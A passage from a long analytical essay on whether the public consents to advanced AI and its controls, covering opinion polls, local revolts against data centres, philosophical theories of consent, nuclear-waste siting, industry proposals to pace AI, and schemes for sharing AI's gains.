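The American division may since have reversed. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain the change, since someone can expect AI to take jobs without worrying about its other dangers. Having a Republican president who supports the AI industry may also have changed how each party's voters see AI. If so, views about AI's dangers are less fixed than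 Borwein and colleagues' account of its economic effects suggests.

### Does fear for jobs weaken faith in democracy?

People who expect AI to take jobs may blame the political system even if no politician has told them to. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* summarises a study by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, which began with survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held that view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active.

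Unemployment or a general distrust of institutions could make someone gloomy about both AI and democracy. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, in Britain and the United States, in which people read about a future where AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. Those who read that AI would replace workers trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage in politics about AI.

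This gives some support to link 1, because expecting a loss reduced trust even without a broken promise. However, trust in institutions isn't the same as perceived legitimacy, and neither experiment measured whether people would obey AI rules. The effect of reading a single scenario may also be brief, as the effect of Battiston and colleagues' statements was.

The results also suggest that people who fear AI may withdraw from politics instead of rebelling, like the workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment who became less inclined to vote. Withdrawal might make governing easier in the short term, but it would also reduce the pressure to regulate AI.

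### What people have done

Most people have not acted on their discontent, and many use AI more than they used to. Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. But King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed deliberately limited their use. Their most common reasons were privacy and security (29%) and a preference for their current way of working (22%), neither of which has much to do with who gets the profits. The survey also found that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI altogether.

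Some workers have resisted collectively. American video-game performers went on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI, and won rules requiring their consent before a company makes a digital copy of their voice or likeness. Besides jobs, much of the dispute was about who could use their work and on what terms, and the performers did not seek to ban the technology.

Street protests have had more varied aims. Reuters reported that on 21 March 2026 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the office of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to demand a pause in AI development. Like the marchers in London that November, they wanted stronger controls than governments had imposed. Far fewer people join such protests than the polls might lead us to expect, just as few people signed Battiston and colleagues' petitions.

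### The revolt against data centres

Opposition to data centres has had much more practical effect. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI models, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that $64 billion of American projects were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in roughly the next three months. The increase was large, though the figures may exaggerate what opponents achieved, because projects also run late for other reasons.

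Several grievances combined in Tucson, in the Arizona desert, where the city council unanimously rejected a huge data centre known as Project Blue in August 2025. Residents had complained about its demand for water and electricity, and were angry that officials had signed confidentiality agreements that kept the name of the intended user, Amazon, from the public. The first complaint was about distributive fairness, because local people would have borne the burdens while customers elsewhere benefited. The second was about procedural fairness. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed much less water, which addressed that objection but not those about electricity and secrecy.

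Electricity bills have turned data centres into an election issue. In November 2025, voters in Georgia removed two Republican members of the state commission that sets electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major topic. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The news organisation Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

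These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because they had consequences. But they don't represent the whole country, since such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Quinnipiac's national poll, a better guide to general opinion, found in March that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one.

It is harder to tell how much of this opposition is about AI. Quinnipiac let opponents choose one or more of three reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include lost jobs, the dangers of AI or the wealth of technology companies. Opponents of the November projects also complained about air pollution. People might raise most of these objections to a factory or a power station, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could still vote against a data centre next door.

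Job creation can also win support for data centres, and 77% of people who supported one in their community gave it as a reason. Data centres take many people to build but relatively few to run, so a town that accepts one for the jobs may later feel misled. That would be a clearer case of perceived betrayal than opposition to an unbuilt project.

These voters were using controls to restrict a technology, as were the Europeans who rejected genetically modified food. They were not resisting a control regime. If a state or national government took away towns' power to refuse data centres, residents, including some who had not cared much about AI, would have a reason to object to that government's authority as well as to the buildings.

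### Threats and violence

A very small number of people have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Other local officials have received threats over similar projects. Such threats could weaken a control regime even if few people approve of them, because councillors and inspectors may become less willing to make unpopular decisions in public.

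In the same month, the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was attacked twice within days. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man accused of the first attack had carried a document warning that AI would cause human extinction. If that was his motive, it had little to do with unfair gains or broken promises, and a share of OpenAI's profits would not have satisfied him. The motive for the second attack is less clear. Groups campaigning for a pause in AI development condemned the violence.

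Most people worry about AI, but it would be a mistake to assume that these attackers speak for them. In the King's survey of work, 22% of the British public and 34% of university students expected AI to eliminate jobs so quickly that it would cause civil unrest. The survey did not measure whether they would take part in that unrest or approve of it. The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had already lost winter work, whereas most workers today still expect AI to leave their own jobs unchanged or improve them.

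## What would count as public consent to powerful AI?

Towns can vote on data centres, but nobody has held a vote on whether companies should build AI far more capable than people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

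The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It could mean a majority of Americans in a poll or a vote in every country. Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes signatories who seem to have different things in mind. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", a description that doesn't mention the public.

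The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 American adults it polled opposed developing superhuman AI either permanently or until someone proves it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complains in the release that AI developers have never asked humanity for its approval and says the institute did ask, although it polled only Americans. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but about 31% had chosen neither position, and some of them may have had no firm view.

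People who are waiting for proof of safety would presumably consent once scientists agreed that AI was safe, but others would still refuse. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. If none of them changed their minds and everyone else consented, support would be 70%. Whether 70% is enough depends on what a majority may decide for a minority.

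### What philosophers have counted as consent

John Locke gave the classic argument for letting the majority decide. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Anyone who agrees to join a community also agrees to accept the majority's decisions. A group that needed everyone's agreement could never act, because some people would always be ill, busy or of another opinion. Someone who loses a vote has therefore still consented to the method of deciding. Locke also allows a community's members to expressly agree to require more than a bare majority, so a country could define "strong" buy-in as two thirds of voters.

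Few people explicitly agree to join their country. Locke argues that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or just travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while doing so. He thinks foreigners must obey on the same grounds, though this doesn't make them members of the society.

For superintelligence, this argument doesn't extend beyond a country's borders. An American majority could bind an American who voted no, but not a Kenyan who has never set foot in the United States. Locke thinks people may form a government without asking outsiders because this leaves the outsiders as free as they were before. That reason doesn't apply to a project that might kill them.

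In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume grants that consent is the best foundation for a government, but says few governments have had it. Most began with conquest or usurpation. Even in England's revolution of 1688, a majority of a body of seven hundred changed the monarch for nearly ten million people. Hume didn't doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly, but nobody gave them a choice.

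Hume was equally doubtful about tacit consent. A poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't simply leave the country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying when his only alternative is to jump into the ocean and drown. Someone who uses AI because an employer requires it is in a milder version of this position. The position is worse with superintelligence, because even a person who gave up every computer would still be exposed to the danger.

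Hume thought people should obey governments because society can't do without them. That reasoning supports controls on AI better than it supports superintelligence, because a society may need the controls to protect itself but has managed without superintelligence so far.

The philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that real consent would create an obligation to obey, but concludes that hardly anyone has given it. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, he points out that citizens rarely make anything like a free promise to obey. Voting isn't such a promise, because everyone understands that people who don't vote have to obey too. Silence can sometimes count as consent, as when a chair asks whether anyone objects to moving a meeting. But *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a set of teaching notes, explains that he sets conditions for this, including that objecting must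 be easy and mustn't do the objector too much harm. The public's silence about superintelligence isn't consent, because nobody has put the question to the public on those terms.

Like Beetham, Simmons objects that rulers could manufacture approval, so he denies that approval creates authority. If a company used misleading advertising to raise support for superintelligence from 40% to 70%, it might satisfy a pollster's test of buy-in, but it would gain no right to proceed.

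The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes several attempts to defend consent as a basis for political obligation. Harry Beran proposed that states should formally ask their members to accept an obligation to obey. Those who refused could leave, secede or live in a territory reserved for dissenters. None of these options would protect them from a worldwide catastrophe caused by AI. David Estlund argues that a refusal to consent is void if it was wrong to refuse. By this argument, a company that rejects reasonable safety rules might still be bound by them. The argument is harder to apply to someone who refuses to be endangered by superintelligence, unless that person has a duty to accept the danger for the sake of others, such as patients the technology might cure.

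Rawls's hypothetical consent depends on what people could reasonably accept, so nobody needs to have agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he thought citizens must be able to endorse their society's basic arrangements freely, not because they are dominated, manipulated or kept uninformed. A constitution that passes this test can bind people to laws they voted against.

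Critics reply that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. In Simmons's example, someone who would have bought a property last year, had they known it was for sale, doesn't have to pay for it now. But asking what people would agree to is still a useful test of whether an arrangement is fair. Rawls applied his principle to the citizens of one society and dealt with relations between nations separately. If we extended it to everyone a technology endangers, the terms would have to be acceptable to Kenyans as well as Americans. A reasonable Kenyan might accept a tiny risk in return for new medicines, but not a large one that mainly enriched Californians. The test is hard to apply because reasonable people, including experts, disagree enormously about the size of the risk.

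### A risk that nobody can avoid

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compared AI governance with five social contract theories, including those of Locke and Rawls, and found that it falls short of all five. One problem they identify is that AI reaches across the world, while most governments have authority only within their own borders.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström insists on informed consent to superintelligence. He rejects the argument that people are confused about what they want and would really prefer a rapid launch, calling it a kind of paternalism. He also objects to accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies in order to give people much longer lives. But requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a permanent ban, because somebody would certainly refuse.

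We don't normally demand unanimity before exposing people to risk. Every driver puts pedestrians in slight danger without asking them. But most pedestrians also benefit from road transport, and the law can punish a careless driver and compensate the victim. Punishment and compensation would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. So it seems reasonable to require much broader agreement for superintelligence than for cars, even if the agreement can't be universal.

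It also seems reasonable to require more agreement for building superintelligence than for banning it, because a ban wouldn't expose anyone to a new danger. But people who die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured would lose a great deal from a ban.

A ban would also have to bind people who hadn't agreed to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a treaty that would prohibit the largest training runs and have inspectors monitor AI chips. The institute thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and the coalition could use economic sanctions where incentives failed to win over other countries. Scher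 and colleagues want few parties to control changes to the treaty so that it can adapt quickly. This is a sensible reason, but it means that most of the world could have to obey the ban without having helped to write it.

Consent may also need to be reversible. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the consent of the governed must be ongoing, so the public needs ways to report problems with AI systems after their release. Such reports could work for a chatbot, which its developer can repair or withdraw. If nobody could switch off a superintelligence, people who had consented to it could not reverse that decision.

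### Polls, elections and referendums

The practical ways of asking the public differ in whom they bind and who can say no:

| Method | Whom the result binds | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Nobody | Respondents, but with no direct effect |
| Election | Everyone under one country's laws | Voters, but only by rejecting a party's whole programme |
| Referendum | Usually everyone under one government's laws | A majority of those who vote |
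| Citizens' assembly | Usually nobody, until a government or the voters adopt its proposals | Its members, though the government can overrule them |
| Company consultation | Nobody, unless the company commits itself | Participants, but only on the questions the company asks |

None of these methods normally gives foreigners a say. Polls also record opinions that may be only a few seconds old.

Elections give governments the power to act, but a party that wins on taxes and immigration can't claim that its voters agreed to superintelligence. Losers usually accept an election result partly because they can win the next one, and that reason would disappear if the winners did something irreversible.

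In a referendum, people vote on one issue at a time, and there is good evidence that direct votes make decisions more acceptable. The economist Benjamin Olken studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects, randomly assigning some to decide by a village-wide vote and the rest at meetings of representatives. Villagers were much more satisfied after a vote and more willing to contribute to the work. Because both methods led to fairly similar projects, the vote itself seems to have caused this. But few people lose much from a village road, so the result may not hold where people think their lives are at stake.

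Over many experiments, the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the authorities had reached it. A referendum on superintelligence might make the losing side a little more willing to accept the result, but people who fear extinction probably would not accept a 51% vote in favour.

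### Can a small group consent for everyone else?

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss an issue before making recommendations. Its members can learn much more about AI than poll respondents can, so their agreement is better informed. However, they agree only for themselves, because the rest of the public did not choose them and cannot vote them out.

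Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum, so people who hadn't taken part in the assembly could still reject its recommendation. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. The government put the question to the voters in 2018, and 66% agreed.

Voters don't always follow a citizens' assembly. In 2004 nearly all the members of an assembly in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new electoral system. About 58% of voters supported it the next year, short of the 60% the government required, and support fell to 39% in a second vote in 2009. The members had spent months studying electoral systems and most voters had not, so the consent of an informed group was a poor guide to what everyone else would accept.

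Governments are free to ignore most assemblies, but doing so can reduce political support. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this in a survey experiment with about 3,100 Belgians, who read about different ways of making a decision. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, an assembly increased political support if the government adopted all its recommendations and reduced it if the government rejected them. Like nearly everyone when an assembly meets, the respondents were judging a process they had taken no part in.

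In France, for example, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to take the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter" and put them to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly by regulation. He later rejected some of them, and his government weakened others. At their last meeting, in 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Macron could have avoided some of this anger by promising less.

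People sometimes value being heard even when it can't change the decision. In a 1990 laboratory experiment by the psychologists E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who gave their opinion after the decision was made thought the process was fairer than students who gave no opinion did, and those who gave their opinion beforehand thought it was fairer still. Consultation that gives people no power is therefore most likely to cause a backlash when the organisers suggest that people will have power and then ignore them.

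### Consultations run by AI companies

Anthropic had been training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles written mostly by its staff. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ideas into a constitution, which overlapped with the company's own by about half, and trained a small model on it.

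The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less bias on a standard test. So public input didn't make the model worse, though it was reasonable to fear that it would. But Anthropic didn't test whether other Americans would accept rules written this way. Anthropic had also chosen the question, so participants could reject a principle but had no say in whether the model was built. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution of its commercial models, but it was free not to.

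Facebook went further in 2009 by promising to treat user votes on its policies as binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed changes that included abolishing these votes. About 88% of the 670,000 people who voted were opposed, but Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million votes. The company made the changes. It had kept its promise, but the threshold was so high that users never had a realistic chance of refusing.

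Meta's Oversight Board works rather like a court, hearing appeals about deleted posts and publishing its reasons. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary and legitimise how a company uses its power over public speech, but not the fact that it has that power. In the same way, a consultation can improve a chatbot's rules without authorising a company to build superintelligence. Abiri wants public institutions to set the most important rules, with company procedures working under them.

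### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

Governments have spent decades asking people to accept a frightening technology. Spent fuel from nuclear power stations stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most experts think the safest solution is to bury it deep underground, but few people want it buried near them.

The United States first compared several sites for its nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada Bill". The governor formally objected to the site in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overruled him. But the state kept fighting in court and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion, and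 Yucca Mountain has never received any waste.

Lack of consent was one of several causes. Scientists also disagreed about how water would move through the rock, and Nevada happened to have a very powerful senator. Officials in the county around the site generally supported the repository because they hoped it would bring jobs. Whether the project had local consent therefore depended on whether "local" meant the county or the state.

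Finland gave municipalities a veto. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository, and Finland has since built it. In Sweden, the waste company SKB met protests when it drilled test holes around the country in the 1980s, so it began asking for volunteers. Residents of Storuman and Malå voted against hosting a repository in the 1990s, and the company went elsewhere. Östhammar, another municipality with a nuclear power station, accepted one in 2020. (Swedish law lets the government override a municipality in exceptional circumstances, but it has not had to.)

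Canada's nuclear waste organisation promised to build only where communities were willing. After considering 22 communities that volunteered, it chose a site in north-western Ontario in 2024, with the agreement of the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. Another First Nation in the region, Eagle Lake, challenged the choice in court, arguing that it should have had a say too.

These cases suggest that a real right to refuse can make acceptance more likely. A community that can leave at any time risks less by starting to talk, and its eventual agreement means more. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Finns and Swedes trust their governments more than Americans do, and the towns that accepted already lived with nuclear power. (Payments to host communities may also have helped.)

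The approach would suit data centres, because a town that refuses one avoids its noise, and another town can host it instead. It's much harder to apply to superintelligence. Refusing the waste protected Malå, and Sweden could still bury it elsewhere. A country that refused superintelligence would be protected only if every other country also refused, so giving each country a right to refuse would let any one of them decide for the whole world.

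### When AI companies propose the controls

In 2026 some of the loudest calls for control came from inside the AI industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

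In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. The suspicion is reasonable, because the largest companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a slowdown could preserve their lead.

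In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave critics another reason for suspicion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

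Supporters of the companies' proposals can reply that a rule isn't bad just because a company suggested it. Amodei's waiting period would fall hardest on companies that already have very strong models, including his own. The companies also know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so a regulator that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. Accusing Amodei of self-interest doesn't answer his argument that the danger is real.

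The companies also disagree about what to limit, which makes a simple conspiracy less likely. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Each company may still prefer a measure that suits its own models, which is a good reason for someone else to choose it.

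In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would help them. It gives much less protection to competitors who agree to sell less or develop more slowly. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether the leaders only campaigned for a slowdown or also promised one another to carry it out.

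Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies share safety warnings without giving them general permission to agree on how fast to work.

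Companies can propose rules without undermining public consent if elected legislators are free to rewrite or reject them and the public can see who proposed what. A private agreement among the companies would not meet these conditions, even if its terms were excellent.

Britain wants governments to take the lead. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The prime minister's office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

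Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. This order is defensible because Parliament can't control what American or Chinese companies build at home. But a law would let British voters' representatives debate and amend binding rules, whereas ministers and diplomats would negotiate the compact. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. Either government could therefore block the compact, while most smaller countries would have no vote on it.

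## Can sharing the gains win acceptance?

Most people will probably never get a vote on advanced AI, but a government or company could offer them a share of the money AI makes. Bergquist's experiments suggest this might help win acceptance, since people in them turned most sharply against a tax when its burden was unfairly shared. But when economists studied similar offers for nuclear waste and carbon taxes, the money often persuaded fewer people than the economists expected.

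### Paying people to live near nuclear waste

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% said yes. When the researchers asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident, only 24.6% did. In a second survey, of 206 people, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Offers went as high as $8,700 a person, but the amount made no difference.

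Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think the money displaced people's sense of civic duty, which economists call crowding out. Someone who believes the waste has to go somewhere may accept it as a good citizen, but once offered money, the same person may start to wonder whether it is enough. In *Motivation Crowding Theory*, Frey and Jegen (2000) add that a payment weakens people's motivation if they find it controlling and can strengthen it if they find it supportive.

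In a simplified version of the theory, a person accepts the site if

b + d + r > h

Here b is the benefit the person expects from the project, d is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, r is the payment and h is the expected harm. Suppose b is 2, d is 4 and h is 5. With no payment, the person accepts, because b + d is 6, which is more than h. If a payment of 2 reduces d to zero, b + d + r is only 4 and the person refuses. The person would accept again if the payment rose above 3.

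Larger offers did not restore the Swiss residents' support, so a lost sense of duty is probably not the whole explanation. Some may have seen the payment as a bribe, and a larger bribe would be more insulting. Others may have taken it as a sign that the site was more dangerous than officials admitted.

The village's later vote fits the survey badly. Année Politique Suisse records that in 1994 the waste company agreed to pay Wolfenschiessen 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, or roughly 1,700 francs a year for each resident. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% of the village's voters agreed to host the company. Perhaps a contract with the whole community seemed less like a bribe to people than cash for themselves, or they took a real vote more seriously than an interview.

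The repository also needed permission from the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, where 52.5% of voters refused it in 1995. The canton's electricity company would have received free power worth another 3.5 million francs a year, but that was only about 100 francs per resident. In 2002, 57.5% of the canton's voters rejected even a test gallery, although Nuclear Engineering International reports that the village, which would have gained financially, was again in favour. The money may have persuaded the villagers, who stood to get most of it, but the project also needed the consent of the rest of the canton.

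### Does payment usually backfire?

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked 6,568 German households how they would vote on a new power line in their neighbourhood. They randomly offered some households a yearly payment of €100, €250 or €500, and told others that their community would get the same amount per household to spend on nature conservation. With no payment, 66.8% would have voted for the line. Support was 62.6% among households offered their own payment. Where the community would get the money, it was 65.5%, which was not significantly different from support with no payment.

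The drop of about 4 points for household payments is tiny compared with the 26 points in Wolfenschiessen, and it was no longer significant when Simora and colleagues left out city residents. They also asked people who had turned down an offer to choose their reasons from a list. Only 10% said the offer was too low, while 37% said it made them suspect that the line would be harmful. This supports the idea that payment can serve as a warning, though it doesn't rule out crowding out. (In experiments with simple tasks, payment has less to reveal. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) cite a review in which only about a third of economic experiments fitted this kind of explanation.)

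Other studies disagree about whether payment helps. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* found that offering residents between $1,000 and $5,000 a year for twenty years did not significantly reduce opposition. Their views depended more on how dangerous they thought the waste would be to future generations, which depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy. But *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found in a randomised experiment that economic incentives made people more willing to accept waste from nuclear power.

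People don't generally seem to find compensation offensive. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) reports that 71% of Swiss people thought the host region should get a reward if it wasn't excessive. Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, paid for the survey, and it is easier to agree that another region deserves a reward than to accept the waste in your own. In a Swedish survey on wind farms, Uppsala University found that requiring developers to pay local property taxes improved general attitudes the most.

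The Swiss survey therefore seems to be an extreme case. Payment may have no effect on opposition or increase it slightly, but there is little reason to expect it to halve support for a data centre.

### The French carbon rebate

Even a generous offer will fail if people don't believe in it. France raised its carbon tax from €7 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, and planned to reach €86.20 by 2022. In late 2018, rising fuel prices set off the mass Yellow Vest protests, and the government abandoned the planned increases.

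A few months later, Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, asked more than 3,000 French people about a hypothetical alternative. It would add a carbon tax of €50 a tonne, or about 11 cents on a litre of petrol, and return all the money by paying every adult €110 a year. Richer households spend more on fuel, so they would pay more tax but get the same rebate.

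Douenne and Fabre estimated from household spending data that 70% of households would gain from the policy, but only 14% of people thought theirs would. A fifth thought it would benefit poorer households, and 10% approved of it.

Telling people the facts changed few minds. Douenne and Fabre found that people correctly took in bad news about the policy but tended to discard good news. The bias was stronger among people who already opposed the tax or felt close to the Yellow Vests, which suggests they judged the evidence by whether they liked its conclusion.

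Some of their doubts were reasonable. Douenne points out that the tax would affect households with similar incomes very differently. A nurse who drives 60 kilometres to work can lose from a policy that benefits most nurses. The state had also never returned the carbon tax to everyone as a rebate before, so people had to trust it to start doing so and to continue. The survey also took place at a bad time. In other years, about half of French people accepted some increase in the carbon tax.

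Believing they would gain made people much more likely to accept the policy. Douenne and Fabre showed each person a randomly chosen version that gave the rebate only to the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of people. Someone just above the poorest third might see a version that included them or one that left them out. Eligibility raised acceptance only modestly, since many eligible people still didn't expect to gain. If, for example, it raised acceptance by 5 percentage points overall and convinced one person in ten that they would gain, the effect on those it convinced would be 50 points, which is about what Douenne and Fabre estimated from their data.

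People can therefore be offered compensation without being confident that they will receive it. Suppose a tax costs a household €80 a year and comes with a rebate of €110. If the household thinks there is only an even chance that the government will keep paying, it values the rebate at €55 and expects to lose €25. For the household to expect a gain, the government could raise the rebate above €160 or make the promise more believable, which would be much cheaper.

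In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* found that 56% of Americans distrusted leaders in government and technology who said AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, while 36% trusted them.

### Who would pay, and who could stop paying?

The main proposals for sharing AI wealth within a country differ in how easily someone could cancel them:

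| Proposal | Who pays | Who can cancel it | What would make it credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | The company, unless outsiders can enforce the contract | A named beneficiary with the right to sue |
| Public fund with donated shares | The company's existing shareholders | The company before the transfer, the government afterwards | An irrevocable transfer to an independent trust |
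| Public fund with compulsory shares | Shareholders of large AI companies | Congress, or a court | Constitutional protection and regular payments |
| Tax on replacing workers | Employers, and their customers if prices rise | The legislature | Money reserved for displaced workers |
| Payments near data centres | The developer, or a town that gives up tax revenue | Either side, depending on the contract | Payment before construction and penalties for default |

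Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a noticeable share of world output. In their example, it would give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion would owe $209 billion ($9 billion from the first band and $200 billion from the second).

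Such a promise costs a company almost nothing to sign today, which makes it easier to agree to but less convincing. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it ended that arrangement and replaced the limit with ordinary shares. This left the non-profit with about a quarter of the company, a stake that could be worth a great deal.

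OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) lists ideas for sharing prosperity, including a Public Wealth Fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund, arguing that wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says the company reportedly offered between 1% and 5% of its shares to start one. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and a 5% annual return on that stake would pay each American about $7 a year.

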